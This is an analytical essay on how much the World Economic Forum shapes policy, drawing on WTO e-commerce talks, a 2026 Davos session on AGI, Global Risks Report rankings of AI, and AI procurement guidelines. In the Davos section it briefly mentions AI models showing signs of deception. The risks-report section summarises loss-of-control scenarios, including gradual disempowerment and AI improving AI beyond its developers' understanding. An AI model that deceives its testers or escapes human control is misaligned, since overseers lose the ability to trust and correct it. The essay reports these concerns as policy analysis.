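The WTO holds ministerial conferences only about every two years, so Davos also gives ministers a fixed date in between that they can treat as a deadline. Journalists there are likely to report even a modest result.

### The breakfast on electronic commerce

WTO members had been discussing electronic commerce since 1998, when they began a programme to study it and agreed for the time being not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They did not intend the programme to produce new rules. At the WTO's conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, a group of 71 members promised "exploratory work together toward future WTO negotiations" in the *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce* (2017). The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia signed, but China and India did not. The group met almost every month in 2018, according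 to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*.

Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the talks, reported that before the announcement at Davos, the sponsors had cancelled a planned launch there after China refused to accept the free flow of data across borders. In mid-December the sponsors changed their minds and planned a ministers' breakfast and a political statement.

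After the breakfast, 76 WTO members confirmed that they intended to start negotiations. They accounted for more than 90 per cent of world trade, according to the three hosts' joint release, *Australia, Japan and Singapore welcome WTO electronic commerce negotiations* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019). The hosts traced the initiative to Buenos Aires and mentioned the WEF only to say where they had met.

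China's behaviour is the best evidence that the occasion mattered. Beijing disliked the phrase "high standard outcome" and held out until the day before, according to *At last minute, China decides to join WTO talks*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Its ambassador, Zhang Xiangchen, then said that the text "could have been better drafted if time allows". This suggests that the deadline, which the sponsors had taken from the Davos calendar, put some pressure on China. But Zhang said China signed because the WTO was in a "deep crisis" and new negotiations might help to revive it, which would have been just as good a reason to sign in Geneva a month later.

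The United States signed the statement but sent nobody to the breakfast because of a partial government shutdown. India and South Africa stayed away because they wanted to keep to the 1998 programme. *Intention to launch e-com pluri talks announced at Davos* (Kanth, 2019) quotes an unnamed envoy from a developing country who said the sponsors disagreed on the core issues but wanted to "create an impression that things are fine". The Daily Star's *China, US among 76 WTO members pushing for new e-commerce rules* reported that India had also argued that the WTO should first finish the Doha Round, an older set of talks meant to help poorer countries. More than half of the WTO's 164 members did not sign.

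### From 76 signatures to a disputed agreement

The envoy was right about the disagreements. In January 2023, 22 members of the group met at Davos again and set a target of "substantial conclusion" by the end of the year (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Members of the WTO Joint Statement Initiative on E-commerce agree to target*, 2023). That November the three convenors announced that they had reached it, but the group had dropped proposed rules on the hardest subjects: the free flow of data, laws that require companies to store data locally, and access to software source code. The United States had withdrawn its support for these rules in 2023 to leave room to regulate large technology companies.

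Some campaigners had described the initiative in 2019 as a favour to Silicon Valley. If technology companies did hope to use it to stop governments from restricting data flows, they failed. The finished text deals with more routine matters. According to a factsheet attached to Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), the parties must:

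- recognise electronic contracts and invoices, with some exceptions
- protect online shoppers from fraud and take measures against spam
- have a legal framework for protecting personal data
- charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions between one another.

By December 2024, 72 of the 91 participants in the talks had endorsed the text. The United States, Brazil and Indonesia were among those that had not. The sponsors then asked in February and December 2025 to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, a step that requires consensus among all members. India, South Africa and several others objected both times.

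On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members (67 if the EU is counted in addition to its 27 states) chose to go ahead without that consensus. Under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), the agreement takes effect for the members that have accepted it once 45 have done so. The convenors are aiming for mid-2027, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

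Comparing the declaration with the WTO's January 2019 list of signatories shows that 18 governments had dropped out of the leading group, including the United States, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Russia. Chile was also missing but said in June that it would soon join. A few of the others may still support the text, which had 73 sponsors by then.

The agreement's legal status is still disputed. At a WTO General Council meeting in July 2026, the US delegation said that it was "not a WTO agreement", and India asked on what basis the group could use WTO institutions. Pakistan shared that concern but had no objection to the agreement's contents, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed her to receive the countries' acceptances. The sponsors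 circulated written answers to India in September. The New Zealand law professor Jane Kelsey argues in *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) that a treaty outside the WTO would have been fairly uncontroversial, but that the sponsors are passing this one off as a WTO instrument.

Countries still have to complete their own procedures. Switzerland's public consultation, for example, runs from 14 October 2026 to 28 January 2027, according to *WTO*, a post on a law professor's blog (Ziegler 2026).

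The initiative therefore has a recorded result and has lasted for nearly nine years, but the WEF deserves little credit for it. Governments had the idea, chose the subjects and wrote the texts. In the 2026 declaration, the sponsors date their commitment from the statement of 25 January 2019, so the breakfast was a step in the talks. But they cite the statement by its date and WTO document number and do not mention Davos.

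A meeting at Davos also can't produce agreement when governments are too far apart. On 22 January 2026, Switzerland brought 21 trade ministers together there to look for compromises before the Yaoundé conference. They discussed the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which the organisers listed among the issues "where consensus was already close at hand", according to the Swiss government's *Davos* (2026). Two months later, WTO members failed to renew the ban, which had been in place for most of the previous 28 years. They could not agree on how long to extend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

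### Data free flow with trust

Two days before the breakfast in 2019, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, gave a keynote speech at Davos on the same broad subject. He called for "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as things like privacy and security are well protected. Japan was due to host the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Osaka that June. Abe wanted the summit to start an "Osaka Track" of talks on data under the WTO, according to the Government of Japan's *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"* (2019).

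Abe also used Schwab's phrase "fourth industrial revolution" alongside the Japanese government's own "Society 5.0". This may show some WEF influence, or just courtesy to his hosts. But the Japanese government coined "data free flow with trust", the phrase that later appeared in international policy, so on the test of text, the influence ran mostly from the government to the WEF.

Taro Kono, who later promoted the idea as a Japanese minister, writes in *Data Free Flow with Trust* that G20 leaders endorsed it at Osaka. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed to create a permanent body for it within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD then set up a community of experts from companies and universities to work on practical obstacles to moving data. Kono had reason to present this as a success, but the OECD's *Data flows and governance*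 also lists the expert community, along with the mapping of new national rules, as part of its work on the idea.

Abe's plan for the WTO did much worse. The electronic commerce talks were the obvious place for rules on data flows, but negotiators dropped the subject in 2023. A smaller group of countries with fewer disagreements has kept the idea alive, but even they have mainly produced discussion and research. Kono himself thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a single set of data rules, at least in the short term.

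Abe's speech was probably useful to Japan, because it gave other governments and companies five months' notice of what he wanted from Osaka. But as chair of the G20, Abe could have raised the subject with its leaders without going to Davos. The WEF does poorly here on the tests of order and alternatives.

### "The Day After AGI"

In the two trade cases, the speakers were politicians who could follow up their own announcements. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum (WEF) gave the stage to two company heads who had strong views on AI policy but no authority to make it. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies build some of the most capable AI models. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed them in a session called "The Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people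 at nearly all mental tasks. The WEF later published a transcript.

Minton Beddoes began by asking how soon AGI would arrive. A year earlier, Amodei had predicted a model as good as a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he still expected that to be roughly right. He expected models that write code and do AI research to speed up the development of each new generation. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Chips and training time could slow the process, but he found it hard to see it taking more than a few years.

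Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate, because a computer can check the answers. In the natural sciences, researchers may have to run an experiment to test a prediction. Hassabis also thought that models still could not come up with new questions and theories, and that one or two ingredients might be missing.

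Minton Beddoes asked Amodei and Hassabis whether recent signs of deception in AI models had changed their minds about loss of control. Amodei said that he had worried about the risk since founding Anthropic, and that the company was studying how its models work internally to understand and correct bad behaviour. He rejected the view that disaster is certain or even the most likely outcome, but thought something could go wrong if companies built the systems badly or raced ahead with "no guardrails". Hassabis called safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and warned that a race between separate projects would make it much harder.

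Both men would have liked more time. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei replied that rival countries were building the same technology and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two could work something out.

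Hassabis was more hopeful about international cooperation. He wanted countries to agree on minimum safety standards for releasing AI systems, and called some form of understanding "vitally needed" because the technology crosses borders. He did not say who should write the standards or what should happen to a company that broke them.

Together, their answers are more worrying than their tone suggests. Hassabis is optimistic about safety if there is enough time and cooperation, but there may be little of either if Amodei is right about how fast AI is progressing and how hard it would be to reach an agreement.

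The order of the questions also affected how much attention catastrophic risk received. Amodei listed his main concerns as controlling AI systems, misuse by individuals (including bioterrorism), misuse by states, and the economic effects. Minton Beddoes began with the economic effects ("Let's start with jobs") and asked about a malign AI near the end, after a public backlash and relations with China. The order was a journalist's choice and not necessarily the WEF's, and many viewers probably cared most about their jobs. It still shows that a discussion can include catastrophic risk but spend more time on other things.

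### What others were saying that week

Kahn's (2026) article in Fortune magazine, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, describes several other talks. At a Google-sponsored event, Hassabis listed what he thought models still lacked, including continual learning and better long-term memory.

Yann LeCun, who won computer science's Turing Award for work on neural networks, was far more sceptical. He spoke at AI House, one of the many venues around the meeting, and argued that large language models, which learn mainly from text, will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He had left Meta in November 2025 to start a company based on a different approach, so he had a commercial interest in the argument, just as Amodei and Hassabis have a commercial interest in people believing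 their models are important.

LeCun disputed the method more than the goal. If he is right, AGI may take longer and need different safety research, but it could still be dangerous. An official who heard LeCun and Amodei in the same week could reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed about timing, but not that preparation can wait. Even Hassabis's "five to 10 years" is short, given that governments have spent nearly nine years on rules for electronic commerce.

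Many business leaders were more interested in making money from the models they already had. Ravi Kumar, head of the technology services company Cognizant, promoted the company's estimate that existing AI could add about $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity if companies reorganised work and retrained staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI did not attend that year.

The WEF gave at least one well-known critic of the AI industry both a formal position and a chance to speak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, co-chairs its council on AGI with Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The council publishes short papers on subjects such as human control and international cooperation. Bengio was also in Davos, and during the week he recorded an interview for the WEF's podcast, which the host described as dealing at length with the dangers of AI.

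### Attention and official action

"The Day After AGI" was popular online and brought two rivals on stage together for the first time since a conversation in Paris the year before. Their discussion of loss of control in front of a business audience may have made the subject more respectable. Anyone pressing a government for safety standards can now quote the head of Google DeepMind in support.

News reports did not always keep the speakers' qualifications. Kahn wrote that, according to Amodei, AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. In the session with Hassabis, Amodei had said models "might" be within a year of doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, and the forecast about jobs covered only entry-level ones. Kahn may have been drawing on another appearance. Even so, a minister who read only the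 article would have got a more definite forecast than Amodei gave in that session.

Views and headlines don't show that governments adopted anything from the session. A government document that cited it would be some evidence that they did, and a rule based on a proposal first made there would be much stronger evidence. Such a rule is unlikely to exist, because little of what Amodei and Hassabis said was new. Amodei said his policy recommendations hadn't changed, and Hassabis said his company had been thinking about the risks since it began 15 years earlier. Minton Beddoes had already questioned both men about timelines in Paris. Governments made several agreements on AI later in 2026, but officials could have heard the same arguments from the same people in many other places.

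The two executives had authority over their own companies, so they could have used the stage to announce a joint commitment, much as the trade ministers did in 2019. Minton Beddoes raised the possibility again at the end. Neither man offered to slow down, and Amodei's main condition for doing so depended on the US government, which at the time favoured selling chips to China.

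## Ranking risks: the Global Risks Report

A few days before Amodei and Hassabis spoke at Davos in January 2026, the WEF published its latest Global Risks Report, a yearly ranking of threats to the world that first came out in 2006. In the preface to *Global Risks Report 2026*, WEF managing director Saadia Zahidi (2026) gives its aim as "focusing global leaders on addressing emerging challenges". The WEF is openly seeking discursive power. Unlike most talk at Davos, the ranking comes with a published method, so outsiders can check how the WEF arrived at it.

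### How 1,300 answers become a ranking

The ranking is based on a survey of people in the WEF's network, which received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The WEF discarded responses that were blank, duplicated or finished in under two minutes, which left 1,302. Only 1,105 of these respondents scored the severity of at least one risk.

According to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 38 per cent of the respondents worked in business, 24 per cent in academia, 13 per cent in civil society, and 10 per cent each in government and international organisations. Business respondents outnumbered academics by less than two to one, whereas business participants at Davos in 2025 outnumbered researchers by about twelve to one. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America. All answers count equally, so an economist's score for AI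 counts as much as an AI researcher's.

The 2026 survey lists 33 risks, from inflation to the collapse of ecosystems. Each respondent scores them from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The World Economic Forum then takes a simple average of each risk's scores and ranks the risks separately for each period. Respondents also choose the one risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year.

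The chapters after the rankings also draw on interviews and workshops with 161 contributors, and on a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies.

In the 2020 edition, the WEF asked about likelihood and impact separately, according to IISD's *Environmental hazards feature in 2020 global risk report*. It now asks for a single number, the "likely impact (severity)", which is awkward for rare disasters. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing most people within ten years and will otherwise do little harm. They could enter 7 for the size of the disaster or 2 for the most likely outcome, so two people with identical beliefs could easily give different scores.

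### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 people score the severity of two risks, with 7 as the maximum. For AI, ten expect a catastrophe and enter 7, while the other ninety enter 3. The average is (10 × 7 + 90 × 3) ÷ 100, or 3.4. For pollution, all 100 enter 4. Pollution ranks higher, although nobody expects it to be more than moderately severe and one person in ten expects AI to be catastrophic. The maximum also means that a respondent who expects human extinction can't give a higher score than one who expects a very bad recession and enters 7.

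The WEF published the actual spread of scores for AI in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024):

| Score | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next two years | 5% | 7% | 16% | 20% | 23% | 21% | 8% |
| Next ten years | 27% | 24% | 22% | 13% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

AI's two-year scores averaged about 3.6, which put it in 29th place, although one respondent in twenty gave it the highest possible score. The ten-year average of 5.3 reflects the high scores much better, because 51 per cent of respondents chose 6 or 7.

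A score of 7 does not necessarily mean mass death, either. The concerns about AI that the WEF listed that year ranged from artificial general intelligence and weapons to job losses and biased decisions. For the 2024 and 2025 editions, the WEF's survey team asked anyone who entered a 7 what worried them. The WEF does not mention this question in its account of the 2026 survey, so it is harder to tell how many of that year's respondents had a catastrophe in mind.

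### AI in three editions

The Global Risks Report grouped AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering until 2023, and has listed it separately since the 2024 edition. The table gives AI's rank and that of misinformation and disinformation, out of 34 risks in 2024 and 33 in both 2025 and 2026.

| Edition | AI, two years | AI, ten years | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years |
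|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

In the 2026 report, AI ranks 25 places higher over the longer horizon than over two years, the largest jump for any risk. Over two years, it ranks just below a shortage of workers. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as still fairly distant, or count it as part of other risks such as war and misinformation.

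The wording of the survey makes the second explanation plausible. The WEF calls the category "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and defines it as the "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition includes generative AI and harm to "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies", so it covers both a biased hiring tool and the end of civilisation. It gives no examples and doesn't mention deaths, whereas the definition of infectious diseases refers to "widespread loss of life".

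The categories also overlap. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reasonably list that risk under AI, biological weapons or infectious diseases, whose definition includes man-made pathogens. Job losses from automation belong under both unemployment and AI.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, separates AI risks that the WEF's respondents scored with a single number. Its 2026 edition sorts them by how the harm comes about: people misuse AI, AI systems malfunction, or widespread use of AI changes society. Loss of control belongs to the second group and job losses to the third, so a reader can see which danger the evidence concerns.

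The WEF's two-year top ten ranks misinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth. AI can make both worse, but AI itself is not in the top ten. This probably favours work on false content and hacking over work on loss of control. The ten-year list draws attention to a wider range of AI risks, since it ranks AI above shortages of food and water, but officials who face elections tend to care more about the next two years.

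Press coverage also omits some of the detail. For the 2025 edition, 2 per cent of respondents chose AI as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. FM magazine's *Misinformation seen as a growing global risk* described them as the only ones "expecting those technologies to lead to adverse outcomes". But each respondent could name only one risk, so the other 98 per cent may have expected trouble from AI too. In the 2026 edition, the share rose to 4 per cent, which placed AI eighth.

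The separate survey of business leaders produced different results. Respondents chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked in the top five in 20 countries and first in three of them, including Germany. The question format may explain part of the difference, because choosing five threats records strong worries that an average would understate.

### Jobs, loss of control and weapons

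The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* has a chapter called "AI at large", which begins with jobs and presents two forecasts. In the first, employers create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and cut 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. In the second, which Amodei gave to the news site Axios, AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years, and unemployment reaches 10 to 20 per cent. The report's worst case is an economy where productivity and unemployment rise together and the owners of AI keep most of the gains.

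The *Global Risks Report* calls loss of control "the ultimate threat to societies" but covers it in only two paragraphs. It describes people handing over one task after another to AI until they have little influence over the economy, culture or government. The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which the report cites. The report adds that if AI agents do more of the work of improving AI, companies may stop understanding their own systems. It does not discuss AI that deceives the people testing it, which Minton Beddoes raised with Amodei and Hassabis the following week.

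The Global Risks Report is more concrete about weapons. An automated warning system could mistake a missile test for an attack and set off another country's automated defences, escalating a crisis in seconds. The report considers this especially serious because some countries are starting to use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems. It also warns that small groups might use AI to design biological weapons, and that military rivals have reasons to deploy AI before testing it properly.

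The remedies are much milder than these warnings, and most concern retraining, social protection and public education. In the last paragraph, the writers call for countries to coordinate on minimum safety standards, and say this would take cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. They don't say what the standards should require.

The WEF had been more specific two years earlier, in the 2024 edition, which listed proposals to license the most powerful models, restrict access to computing power, make companies disclose incidents and set up a system of audits. It also criticised the industry for regulating itself inconsistently and for cutting teams that worked on responsible AI. *Global risks 2034*, a chapter of that edition, suggested that AI's high ten-year rank reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks.

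The 2024 text is strong evidence that the WEF will publish things technology companies don't want to read. The 2026 text suggests that its attention to controls on AI companies has since narrowed. The survey doesn't explain the change, because respondents ranked AI slightly higher as a ten-year risk in 2026 than in 2024. The WEF may have wanted to cover new ground, or thought that governments had lost interest in licensing.

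### Infectious disease before COVID-19

One way to check the method is to look at how it ranked infectious disease before COVID-19. The WEF had included the risk in every edition, according to Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, but its rank varied a lot. It was the top risk by impact in 2006, when many people feared bird flu, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). In 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it came second by impact. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* counts 2015 as its only appearance in the top five, which conflicts with the 2006 ranking, perhaps because the WEF has renamed and merged its categories.

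The WEF published the *Global Risks Report 2020* on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan. Infectious disease ranked tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood, and the report did not mention COVID-19. It did warn that "progress against pandemics is being undermined by vaccine hesitancy". This was a good warning about vaccination, but it would not have led a health minister to prepare for a new virus.

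A year later, infectious disease ranked first by impact. It also led the risks that respondents expected to become critical within two years, as Reuters' *Epidemics lead world's biggest short-term risks* (2021) reported. By the 2026 edition, it had dropped to 27th for the two-year outlook and 22nd for the ten-year outlook.

A government that set its priorities by the 2020 ranking would have put several other dangers ahead of a pandemic, which ranked tenth by impact. Tenth is still fairly high on a long list, and it would be unfair to blame the respondents for failing to predict the month a pandemic would begin. Zahidi says plainly that the report does not offer predictions. The WEF had helped to found CEPI, the fund for epidemic vaccines, in 2017, so some people in its network took the danger very seriously, but the average ranking did not reflect their concern.

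AI's 30th place over two years is therefore poor evidence that the next two years are safe. The survey answers are also more than a year old, which is a long time in AI. Infectious disease topped the list in 2006, then fell and returned to first place only after COVID-19 became a disaster. If AI follows the same pattern, its rank will rise too late to help prevent any irreversible accident.

### Leading opinion or following it

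Other risks have also moved with the news. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which includes tariffs and sanctions, rose from ninth to first in the two-year outlook of the 2026 edition, after a year of trade disputes. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) ranked armed conflict as the most likely crisis of the coming year, up from eighth, with wars under way in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. The Forum's review of 20 years of its own rankings found that fear of asset bubbles peaked during and just after the financial crisis, then fell sharply.

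Even the ten-year ranking, which should be steadier, sometimes changes sharply. Crime and illicit economic activity climbed 16 places in 2025, to 15th, and fell 14 places in 2026. The world's prospects for the next decade are unlikely to have changed that much twice in two years. AI's ten-year rank has hardly moved since 2024, which suggests that opinion about it is more settled, though that covers only three editions.

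A ranking that follows the news could still influence governments, for example by showing ministers that their peers share a worry. The report does circulate among officials. PreventionWeb's *Global risks report 2026* (2026) summarizes it on a UN website about disaster risk, and UN-SPIDER's *Extreme weather events, major disasters among top five in Global Risks Report* summarizes the 2020 edition. A French ministry's library catalogues the WEF's 2026 report. These examples show that officials can find the report, but not that they use it. A national risk register that moved AI up and cited the WEF's ranking as a reason would be much better evidence, as would a parliamentary inquiry that began with the WEF's findings. Even then, the officials might have had other sources for the same view.

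The report may more easily influence the WEF's own programme. IISD notes that it informs the WEF's initiatives throughout the year, so a highly ranked risk may lead to more panels and working groups.

The dates suggest that the WEF did not lead opinion on catastrophic AI risk. It first asked about AI as a separate risk in a survey that ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023, and it published the results in January 2024. Before those results came out, governments had signed a declaration at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit that warned of catastrophic harm. Later editions of the report may have helped keep attention on the subject, but about a tenth of the respondents in 2026 worked for governments, and to that extent the report was giving officials' own views back to them.

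## Writing guidance on AI: the WEF's alliance and national centres

The Global Risks Report covers what people in the WEF's network worry about but contains little advice on what to do. The WEF offers that advice in separate toolkits, papers and reports, many of them for governments. The influence of this guidance is fairly easy to trace, because a ministry that adopts a toolkit often publishes its own version, which can be compared with the original.

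### Centres, fellows and trials

The WEF opened its first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added centres in Japan and India, according to its *Three new centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution announced* (2025). The WEF's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* lists 24 centres in 18 countries. The hosts include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda, Ukraine and Vietnam (Business Report, 2026).

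The WEF says the national centres are independent and adapt their work to the host country's needs. Recent projects range from online public services in Serbia to a quantum technology framework in Saudi Arabia. A host government can therefore use a centre to pursue plans it already had, and a centre's work doesn't necessarily reflect the WEF's agenda.

The centres also host fellows on loan from governments and companies. Fellows draft guidance with WEF staff, and interested governments try it out. A government may therefore adopt a text that its own employee helped to write. The employee's involvement probably makes adoption more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom.

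### Guidelines for buying AI

The clearest example is the guidelines for governments that buy AI. Public bodies usually buy AI systems from companies instead of building their own, so the purchase terms largely determine who can test and inspect the systems.

The WEF, the UK's Office for AI and the companies Salesforce and Deloitte introduced the first version of the AI procurement guidelines for governments in September 2019, after about ten months of work, according to VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019). By then the UK and Bahrain had agreed to test them. The Bahrain Economic Development Board's *Bahrain and UK first in the world to pilot new artificial intelligence* (2019) announced the Bahraini trial that July at a WEF meeting in Dalian, China.

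The World Economic Forum's full toolkit, *AI Procurement in a Box*, followed in June 2020. Two of its five lead authors were on loan, one from the Office for AI and one from Deloitte's Canadian business. The others were a WEF project leader, a student fellow from McGill University and a director of government affairs at the software company Splunk. The many contributors included Google Cloud's head of AI policy, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and officials from Britain, Bahrain and Dubai.

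Under the toolkit's ten guidelines, buyers should describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, and explain why AI might help. They should assess the risks before inviting bids, check that they have suitable data, and keep testing the system after they buy it.

The drafters wrote that companies were generally wary of stricter purchasing rules, but that sensible rules could make officials less reluctant to buy and "actually open new markets for companies". Some of the advice still goes against the interests of large suppliers, such as the recommendation that buyers insist on open licensing terms so that they don't become dependent on one company.

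The toolkit's list of factors for a risk assessment includes sensitive data, effects on vulnerable groups and job losses, but not catastrophic risk. The drafters treated policing and social services as especially risky uses. Omitting catastrophic risk was reasonable in guidance for officials buying the AI systems of 2020, but it means the guidelines' success is little evidence of whether the WEF widened attention to that risk.

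### From the WEF's toolkit to British guidance

On 8 June 2020, the day the WEF announced its toolkit, the British government published its own version, *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020). It acknowledged that the guidelines "were initiated through" a WEF project. Like the toolkit, they have ten main points, and some sentences are the same in both documents. Both say that "Government spending can be used to create a fair, competitive market" and tell officials to "define if and how" they will share data with vendors.

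The British guidelines differ from the WEF's in places. They refer officials to British law on equality and social value, and they begin with the department's strategy for adopting AI, whereas the WEF's begin with the choice of purchasing process. They also give the danger of depending on one supplier its own heading, while the WEF's cover it only as a sub-point of the tenth guideline.

Several other public bodies used or tested the guidelines. The World Economic Forum (2020) described trials in Britain and Dubai, and *AI Procurement in a Box* (Langevin, Fassio and Pigot, 2022) described two later ones in Brazil.

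| Public body | What it did with the guidelines |
|---|---|
| UK business department and Food Standards Agency | Used them in purchases |
| UK transport department and defence laboratory | Tested them in workshops |
| Dubai Electricity and Water Authority | Applied them to a proposal for a chatbot that answers executives' questions about data |
| São Paulo Metro | Applied them while preparing to buy software that predicts which rails need maintenance |
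| Hospital das Clínicas, São Paulo | Planned how to combine data from more than 60 systems before adopting AI |

The hospital's experience showed that the toolkit was of limited use to a buyer whose data was not ready. The WEF and its Brazilian centre published a follow-up that covered basic infrastructure, data management and staff, and added indicators for judging whether a purchase had succeeded. The metro also carried out what Langevin and colleagues call Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm an automated system might do.

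Bahrain went further and issued its own guideline. Bahrain.bh's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the national government portal, says that the guideline's purpose is "to regulate" government purchases of AI and that Bahrain developed it with the WEF.

Almost all of these accounts come from the WEF or its partners. They are good evidence that officials used the guidelines, but they don't show that the officials bought better AI systems as a result.

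### Are the British guidelines still in use?

The British guidelines were never binding, but the government still directs officials to them. The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a notice to all central government departments, lists them among the available guidance and names the WEF as a joint publisher. The Crown Commercial Service, which arranges purchases for British public bodies, links to them section by section in its *AI Buyers Guidance*. By December 2025 the UK Government had neither updated nor withdrawn them, and its newer page, *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2025), still directed readers to them in May 2026.

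The guidelines have not been updated in six years, which is a long time for AI guidance. They came out more than two years before ChatGPT and deal mostly with machine learning systems that find patterns in data. The government has since written separate guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, so officials now have to work out how the documents relate to each other.

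In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, a post on a public procurement blog, Sanchez-Graells calls the guidelines limited and argues that officials need considerable expertise to apply the government's guidance as a whole. *Buying AI* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to English local government and found no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit, including 14 for fairness alone.

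*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a follow-up based on interviews and a workshop, found that some councils were buying AI because they felt pressure to innovate and save money. Council staff often knew much less than suppliers and could not easily check their claims. This is also a problem for the WEF's toolkit, which advises buyers to talk to suppliers "early and frequently". That works well only if buyers can tell when a supplier is exaggerating. The British guidelines were mainly for central government, which may have more expertise, so the findings on councils don't show that the guidelines failed there.

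### Who steered whom?

The guidelines meet the tests for steering better than most of the WEF's earlier efforts. The British government acknowledged that the work began in a WEF project, and whole sentences carried over from that project. Officials published and used the guidelines, which have lasted more than six years. By contrast, the G8 leaders left most of what was distinctive in the WEF's proposals out of their charter.

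The WEF's influence looks weaker when we consider what governments would have done without it. Canada already had a directive that sorted automated decisions into four levels of risk, and the WEF's drafters recommended it as a model. The British government had published a general guide to using AI in the public sector and a framework on data ethics, and would probably have eventually written guidance on buying AI. The WEF may have made that guidance appear sooner and given officials a chance to compare approaches with companies and other governments.

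It's also unclear how much the WEF influenced Britain and how much Britain used the WEF. A British official was a lead author of the toolkit, and the British government's endorsement helped the WEF promote it abroad. Bahrain's government adopted guidelines that it had first tested alongside Britain, which is a clearer case of an idea moving between countries through the WEF.

### The alliance changes its name

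The WEF turned to generative AI in 2023. That April it held a summit that produced the Presidio Recommendations, which deal with responsible development, open innovation and social progress, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *World Economic Forum*. These themes are general, and the recommendations are not binding. They came out about six months before governments met at the AI Safety Summit, so they may have influenced it, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

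In June 2023 the WEF launched the AI Governance Alliance to continue the work. It aimed to spread the benefits of generative AI "while ensuring equitable and sustainable global impacts", as iTnews' *World Economic Forum launches AI Governance Alliance* reported. IBM and Accenture, which both sell AI services, led it with the WEF as "knowledge partners". TUM's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich, lists the three original areas of work:

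- safe systems and technologies
- responsible applications and transformation
- resilient governance and regulation.

The WEF has since renamed its alliance the AI Global Alliance. The WEF's *About the AI Global Alliance* puts the membership at 603 people from more than 500 organisations and says that the alliance "drives the global adoption" of AI that is transparent, accountable and in line with society's needs. The WEF's *Initiatives* now lists the use of AI across industries as the first area of work, followed by MINDS, a programme that recognises organisations for using AI well.

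The World Economic Forum seems to have shifted the alliance's emphasis from governance towards business before changing its name. In *Our Impact 2024-2025*, the alliance still had its old name but was already promoting "responsible and effective adoption" to transform industries and make countries more competitive. It was also working with AI companies and their chief scientists on technical safeguards.

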